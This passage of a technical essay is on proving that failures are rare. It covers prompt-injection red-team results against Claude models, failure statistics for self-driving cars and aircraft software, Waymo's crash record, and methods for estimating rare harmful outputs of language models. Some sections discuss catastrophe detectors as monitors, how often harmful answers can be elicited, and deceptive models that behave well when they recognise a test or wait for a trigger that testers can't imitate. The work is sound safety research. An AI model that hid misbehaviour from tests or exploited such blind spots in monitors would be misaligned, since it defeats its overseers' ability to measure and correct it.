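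Two features of the testing limit what can be concluded from this ranking. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyber or biology risk, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs on the fixed test, so Fable 5.1's poor result against the trained attacker may partly reflect the older model. Anthropic also points out that the trained attacker had the unusual advantage of having practiced on the same scenarios, and that a real attacker who tried 200 times would run a greater risk of detection.

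Attackers also improve between model releases. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that attacks in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. The trained attacker in the later card succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in 27 of 40 coding scenarios. The tests differ, so this doesn't mean that Opus became less robust, but it does show that a perfect score against one attacker doesn't guarantee the same result against the next. Results also depend on the setting. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%.

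The average success rate also doesn't show which tasks are most vulnerable. If each attempt on Sonnet 5 had an independent 0.3% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts per scenario would break about 18 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke only seven, so the failures were concentrated in a few tasks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded much more often, but they were also unevenly distributed, with nine scenarios withstanding all 200 attempts while others failed repeatedly. A developer who looks at the results for each scenario can keep the agent away from the tasks where it fails or require a person's approval for them.

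## Demonstrating rare failure rates in self-driving cars and other learned components

A developer who promises a tolerable failure rate has to prove that failures are rare enough, which is harder than proving with a successful attack that a system can fail. The evidence is mostly a long series of trials without a failure. Among learned systems, self-driving cars have the largest public record of such trials, and engineers were debating what these records can prove long before cars used neural networks.

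### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, that the trials are independent, and that $n$ trials produce no failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

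*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

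Showing an improvement usually takes far more driving. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers still kills people, about 8.7 per billion miles instead of 10.9, and a low count may be luck. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ the car's true rate, the required distance is roughly

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2$$

The first number in the numerator sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a 20% improvement, the formula gives 11 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the safer cars about 99, with random variation of about 10 either way. At 5 billion miles, the safer cars would pass the test only half the time. For a 5% improvement, the formula gives 215 billion miles.

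| What is counted | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

These distances assume that the death rate for human drivers is known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. However, a very large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would have a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

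### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Two papers from 1993 reached similar conclusions about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft program whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, its average time to failure would be 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

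Reliability growth models extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as testers find and repair faults. Engineers had hoped this would save testing time. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% per input to under 0.1% over six stages of repair. The fitted trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

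Testers can reach the same target much sooner for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run ten inputs a second, they need only 16 days. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so tests can't supply inputs much faster than real operation does.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for a time $t_0$ without failure will run for a further time $t$ without failure is

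$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Hubinger's estimate for models that misbehave at random has the same form, so it also gives a 50% chance that a failure-free run will be followed by another of the same length. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another million hours without failure is 0.1%.

Repairing faults gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Both papers also express doubt that running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote would be reliable enough. Experiments had found that such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

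These arguments show a limit on what people can know about a system before it goes into use. They don't show that the system is unsafe, and even a program with no faults couldn't meet the same standard of proof.

### Confidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock base their calculation only on a car's mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would develop a self-driving car without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already have in its safety. In Bayesian statistics, this earlier confidence is called a prior. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but they may be able to justify one statement about it.

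Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such a partial belief and assumes the least favorable prior that fits it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, laid some of the groundwork. Suppose that an engineer has a confidence $\theta$ that the death rate is at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to show that it is at most $b$. The least favorable prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After $n$ miles without a death, the engineer's confidence is then at least

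$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-bn}}$$

An engineer who was 90% confident beforehand that the car was at least ten times as safe as human drivers needs 76 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. An engineer who was only 50% confident beforehand needs 300 million miles, slightly more than the rule of three requires. If the engineer believed only that the car was at least as safe as human drivers, no number of miles without a death raises the guaranteed confidence, because under the worst-case prior, cars that meet that standard and cars that miss it have almost the same death rate as human drivers.

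The method makes the role of judgment visible but can't replace it. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they argue that careful development is better evidence that software has no faults than that it has some particular low failure rate. That may help with a small controller, but few people would assign much probability to a neural network having no faults.

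An operator can also build confidence in stages. A small fleet drives first, and its record supports deploying a somewhat larger one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes this practice as "confidence bootstrapping" and cites an argument that it is inevitable. Expanding gradually limits the harm at each stage if the safety claim is wrong, but the public still bears the remaining risk while the operator collects evidence.

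### Dangerous scenarios and minor crashes

Most miles are uneventful, so a simulator can save time by skipping them. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and a car hits one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. That makes one collision per 100 million miles. Ruling out a higher rate would take 300 million miles on the road without a collision, but only 3,000 simulated encounters without one.

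Importance sampling, which Tamar and colleagues used in training, extends this to many scenarios at once. If the simulator draws each scenario $x$ with probability $q(x)$ instead of its real frequency $p(x)$, the corrected estimate of the failure probability is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The correction's accuracy depends on how well the developer knows $p(x)$. If pedestrians step out five times as often as assumed, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. Simulated pedestrians must also react as real ones do, and the estimate omits any kind of accident that the simulator never generates, however common it is in reality. Littlewood and Strigini conceded in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but noted that the doubts then concern the test equipment and the program that decides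 whether each answer was correct.

Scenario tests are very good at exposing unsafe systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only six of the 14 required competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous scenarios. Rejecting such a system takes no subtle statistics, but it is harder to assess one that passes.

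Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software would handle the kinds of crashes that kill people now, but reconstructions of human crashes can't include those that only the software would cause.

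The remaining shortcut is to count less severe events. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will keep protecting people whoever drives. About a million miles would then be enough, or one year for 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This assumes that self-driving cars' crashes are deadly about as often as human drivers' crashes. Waymo's own figures give a reason for caution, since the share of its injury crashes that are serious is quite different from the share for human drivers.

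### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance on surface streets, weighted toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It publishes the differences and percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

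| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The counts include crashes that other people caused. Waymo uses standard methods for rare events to calculate 95% confidence intervals. By these methods, three serious crashes are consistent with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 for that distance, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. If Waymo's 183 injury crashes had been serious as often as human drivers' are, about ten would have been serious instead of three. Using injury crashes as a proxy therefore understated the benefit here, although a different fault could make the proxy overstate it.

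The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, and those with pedestrians from 93 to 7. Rear-end crashes fell only from 169 to 88 and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo did this analysis itself, though it used methods from its peer-reviewed papers and published the data. The crash rates for human drivers are less certain than the intervals suggest, because people don't report every crash. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate by assuming that 32% of these crashes are never reported to police, but it doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

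IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, also found a large benefit. Researchers at the institute, a safety organization funded by insurers, read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that found similar reductions in insurance claims. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below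 those of people in recent car models.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver in the same places, but they don't establish whether the average driver is the right standard.

The record is not yet long enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their national rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets because it covers all roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it groups them with serious injuries. A single event can also change the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and knocked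 him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count that ignores fault would include his death, but a count of deaths caused by the software might not.

Other operators provide much less evidence. *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles* (Hawkins, 2023) contrasts Waymo's record with that of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, which paused its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, compared with 89 for Waymo, including those with a supervising driver. But companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo does, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, but this can't show how often each company crashes. Waymo's results therefore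 can't be extended to self-driving cars in general.

### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same while the miles accumulate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller groups would have less statistical power and that researchers do the same for other safety technologies. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of the service, but it provides weak evidence about the current release. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system.

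Suppose a release stays in use for four weeks at 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026. If those 16 million miles pass without a serious crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.19 serious crashes per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21. For deaths, the bound would be about 17 times the national human rate. A developer who discards the miles driven by earlier releases knows almost nothing about the new release's death rate, while one who keeps them must argue that the update didn't make driving more dangerous. To show this, Waymo relies on a separate review, in which it tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria before deployment.

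Crash counts are also weaker evidence in a new city. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there. Atlanta has since reached 8.6 million miles without a crash involving serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, and a service exactly as dangerous as they are would have a 15% chance of having none, so the apparent 100% reduction could be luck. Austin's 21 million miles without such a crash are enough to pass the 95% test. Neither city's record provides much evidence about driving in snow, which is rare everywhere in Waymo's comparison.

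### School buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had failed to stop for school buses. The company had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of that month, and according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, it reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These facts are compatible because illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash.

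Such a fault could stay hidden for a long time. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that cars meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally pass one in ten, and hit a child on one in 10,000 of those passes. Over 170.7 million miles, they would make about 1,700 illegal passes, with an 84% chance of hitting no children. If someone thought to count illegal passes, the count would reveal the fault within a few hundred thousand miles.

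The fault was also systematic, as software errors are, so the risk is concentrated on children getting on and off buses instead of spread evenly across all miles driven. If the company expands into districts with more school buses, the danger grows even if the software stays the same. But because the cars share software, one successful repair can fix the whole fleet.

### Learned components in aircraft

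Aviation has long set stricter numerical targets than road transport, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours excluded software faults. For software, regulators relied on a prescribed development process. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini summed up that position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that software achieved it, accepting some other, insufficient method of certification.

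The substitute is harder to apply to a learned component. Reviewers can trace ordinary code to written requirements, but a network's individual parameters are set by training and have no such requirements. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) attributes the slow adoption of machine learning in aviation largely to lagging regulation and the lack of standard certification policies. According to the paper, the key to approval is to demonstrate reliability quantitatively over the whole operational domain, meaning all the conditions in which the system must work.

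A drone race shows why testing should cover the whole domain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes drones, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. After the organizers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed the drones. No number of flawless laps on the original track would have revealed this weakness.

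## Estimating failures of language models that are too rare to observe

A self-driving car builds up its safety record one mile at a time, but the developer of a language model can choose the inputs, read the probability of each possible answer and inspect the network's internal state. This extra information might let developers estimate failure rates far below the limit that the rule of three sets for plain testing.

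### A model, a distribution and a detector

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the problem its standard form. A model $M$ turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$, a distribution $D$ states how often each input occurs, and a catastrophe detector $C$ returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. Low probability estimation is the task of finding

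$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

when no sample contains a catastrophe. A million random samples will almost certainly contain none whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$, so their average can't tell the two apart.

A red team, which searches for failures on purpose, may find none and still have had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding one. The center proposes estimating that chance by using the team's procedure, rather than ordinary use, as the distribution $D$. Like Hubinger's pseudo-inputs, this approach covers dangerous inputs that nobody has managed to write down.

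The detector needs a reasonable chance of catching anything people would consider a catastrophe, and a useful model must be able to avoid triggering it almost entirely. The center counts destroying all life on Earth as a catastrophe but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, which is a higher bar than Christiano set in 2016. Its default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector. This system would have extra time, could query the stronger model, and could flag anything it can't interpret. It may be too slow to check every output during deployment, and blocking an output at a critical moment could itself be disastrous.

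A detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it catches one in 1,000, the estimate will be 1,000 times too low, but it will still distinguish a model that sometimes deliberately causes a catastrophe from one that never does. The detector fails if it can never recognize some kind of catastrophe and the model can identify that kind. False alarms can also hide the difference between a deceptive model and a harmless one. If harmless outputs set off the detector on one input in a million, and a deceptive model is caught on one in a billion, their estimates differ by only 0.1%. The center admits that it doesn't know how to build a detector that avoids both problems. It has set this aside because it considers the estimation itself more likely to fail.

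### Importance sampling

Importance sampling works for text much as it does in driving simulators. The tester draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that makes failures more common and weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the real distribution.

Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains two unusual words, each of which appears independently in one prompt in 10,000, so the failure probability is $10^{-8}$. A tester who suspects these words generates 10,000 prompts in which each appears 10% of the time. About 100 prompts contain both, and the model fails on all of them. Each of these prompts is a million times rarer in reality than in the test, so it gets a weight of $10^{-6}$. The estimate is $100 \times 10^{-6} / 10{,}000 = 10^{-8}$, which matches the true failure probability. Random testing would need about 300 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

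As in a simulator, the estimate leaves out failures that the tester doesn't suspect. If another pair of words causes failures just as often, the estimate will almost certainly stay near $10^{-8}$, half the true value.

### Estimating from internal activations

The alternative is to study the network's activations and extrapolate to states that no sampled input produced. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on small language models with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and established the true rates with 4.3 billion random samples. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

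The main activation method splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 samples can thus yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include very rare events. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

Both versions of importance sampling that Wu and Hilton tried were more accurate than the activation method, which beat a simple extrapolation from a normal curve. They remain interested in activations because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, we can estimate the probability of a given hash by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. Training a model to lower an importance sampling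 estimate amounts to adversarial training, whereas lowering an activation-based estimate could also remove failures that no search can find.

The result depends partly on how the comparison scores errors. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat{p}$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needs the estimate wouldn't have.

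Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this loss with one that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also introduced an activation method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many plausible internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new states near them, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the states at each of eight stages, the estimate is $10^{-8}$.

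On the same three models, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did best on two models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, the activation method beat the staged one because it tends to overestimate. That bias is useful when the main concern is missing a catastrophe, but it is largest for the rarest events, so the method is poorly suited to showing that a model meets a very low target failure rate.

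Both comparisons are far from realistic failures. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and a simple filter could block any single dangerous token. Internal states that a method generates may not correspond to any possible text. Even the "true" rates are uncertain, since an event with a one-in-a-billion probability occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

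### From hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

Jones and colleagues work with realistic queries and much larger models. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behavior, and predict how high the worst one will be among many more queries. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the highest elicitation probability to expect among $n$ queries, their method assumes that for large $n$

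$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a third with every further tenfold increase. Among 100,000 queries it will be about 1.8, so the riskiest query should produce the behavior 1.7% of the time.

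The main test used automatically generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical curve.

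For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes much less compute than sampling answers but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Their longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would take more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking it at that scale would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

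### Rare answers to the same question

Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. Their finding that Llama-3.1-8B answers far more requests harmfully over 10,000 attempts holds for all five models they tested. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Likeliest answer only | 10,000 sampled answers |
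|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so they apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

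These more efficient estimates also showed how much the risk of a harmful answer can depend on a request's wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. Estimates for many wordings are therefore more useful than an estimate for one, which reveals little about how the model handles the topic. Using 30% of the reworded requests, they accurately predicted the highest risks among the other 70%.

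Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe variant, but they blend it with the original model in different proportions. They measure how often each blend gives harmful answers and extrapolate to the original. In their experiments, once the rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased. For example, if the rate is 10% for a blend with 40% of the original model, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, the forecast for the original is 0.01%.

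One test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to identify which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. The 30-fold figure measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, not how accurate its probabilities are. The straight line has also only been observed in these models and may not hold elsewhere.

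### The matching sampling principle

A thirtyfold saving helps a developer measure a failure rate of one in 100,000, but it isn't enough to measure a rate of one in a trillion. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such low rates by deducing them from a network's structure. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if an output meets three conditions, and an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one output in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

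The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a standard for such methods, called the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator $G$ that is at least as accurate as random sampling for about the same amount of computation. The estimator receives the network's parameters $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ of its structure, which can't be much longer than the parameters themselves. To keep the explanation from simply stating the answer, the principle splits each input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and asks for the average output in randomly chosen contexts:

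$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which the center defines only loosely as reasoning from structure instead of generalizing from examples. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, but the explanation gives no reason to expect anything other than 0. Estimating by sampling would give an average output close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, until a better explanation showed why the network outputs 1. The explanation is meant for an algorithm, and people may find it as incomprehensible as the network.

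An estimator that only matched sampling wouldn't help with catastrophes, which are too rare for sampling to be useful. The center expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit, but this is a hope that doesn't follow from the principle.

### Random networks and trained ones

The center's researchers have developed an algorithm that is more efficient than sampling for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The parameters are random, as they are before training, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The algorithm describes the activations in each layer by their means, correlations and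 further statistics, called cumulants, that measure departures from a normal distribution. It then calculates how each layer changes these statistics, without running the network on any input.

For a fixed number of layers of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the units compute polynomials. In experiments with more common units and a width of 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current program often takes longer to run than sampling.

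The algorithm's advantage grew for rare events. It estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. It still beat the alternatives at probabilities close to two in 100 million. With the same amount of computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything much rarer than one in 5,695. The researchers also trained a small network by minimizing the algorithm's estimate of the loss, without drawing any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. If it worked for large models, training could account for a catastrophe that had never occurred in a sample.

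Estimation is much harder for large trained models. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction in which the step from one stage of training to the next is still missing. In a random network, the activations stay close to a normal distribution, so a few statistics describe them well. Training can make more complicated patterns important, and the estimator would need to keep updating which ones it tracks. In 2025 the center reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final parameters. The current algorithm also needs a mathematical formula for the inputs, which nobody has for human language.

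An estimator that works through a network layer by layer can also lose essential information. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, calculates it again in the next layer and checks whether the two results agree. The results always agree, but an estimator that hasn't kept track of how the first one was calculated will treat them as independent coin flips and put the chance of agreement at 50%.

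A fast method that is accurate for every possible network almost certainly doesn't exist, because the problem is at least NP-hard. The center replies that an estimator needs only as much information as the process that produced the network. If training can find a dangerous behavior, a second process that runs alongside it and records why training made each change might explain that behavior with a similar amount of computation. Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, considers this its riskiest assumption and puts the probability that it holds below 50% in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He notes that nobody can yet predict how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple class of mathematics problems without running it. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant.

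### Inputs that only deployment supplies

Each of these estimates holds only for the distribution the tester chose. Jones and colleagues assume that real queries resemble the test queries, but they point out that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. An estimator could then in principle detect a dangerous input, but the estimate would be hard to interpret. If the input has a probability of one in a trillion under the broad distribution but makes up one in a million real queries, the estimate is a million times too low.

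Rare failures are hardest to estimate in a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated. Methods that extrapolate from a model's answers to test queries may then measure only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. Testing a less safe variant of the model may not help, because the variant could answer harmful requests more readily and still hide a separate goal in anything that looks like a test.

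The Alignment Research Center hopes that a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for real use. If it does so once in a trillion tests, no feasible number of samples would expose it, but an estimator that could distinguish $10^{-12}$ from zero would. However, the model may instead be waiting for a specific event that it expects and the testers can't imitate. The center concedes that the estimate would then miss the danger unless the estimator had as much information about future inputs as the model does.

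## Human error as the standard for AI

One argument against demanding a worst-case guarantee from AI is that nothing meets that standard, including people. No medical school tests its students on every situation they could face, and no one can inspect a driver's brain for a hidden trigger. Society still lets people operate on patients, fly aircraft and run nuclear plants based on their training and record. On this view, an AI system only needs to be at least as safe as the person it replaces.

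That is a good answer to anyone who rejects an AI system only because it lacks a guarantee. But it does not show that human reliability is the right target, because two systems with the same average error rate can fail in very different ways.

### How often people fail

Engineers in hazardous industries have estimated human error for decades. One common method, HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), assigns a basic error probability to each type of task and multiplies it when conditions make errors likelier. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through some 25,000 papers and other sources to update the multipliers, and found 180 papers with good enough evidence. These are some of the largest effects they expect:

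| Condition | Errors multiplied by up to |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | 17 |
| Time pressure | 11 |
| Distraction | 4 |
| Working at 3 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. | 2.4 |
| Strong emotional stress | 2 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |

If a technician normally makes some mistake once in 1,000 attempts, unfamiliarity could raise the rate to 17 in 1,000. People, too, therefore get much worse under distribution shift. Multipliers like this one rest partly on expert judgment, and Bell and Williams are more confident about which conditions matter than about the exact size of each effect.

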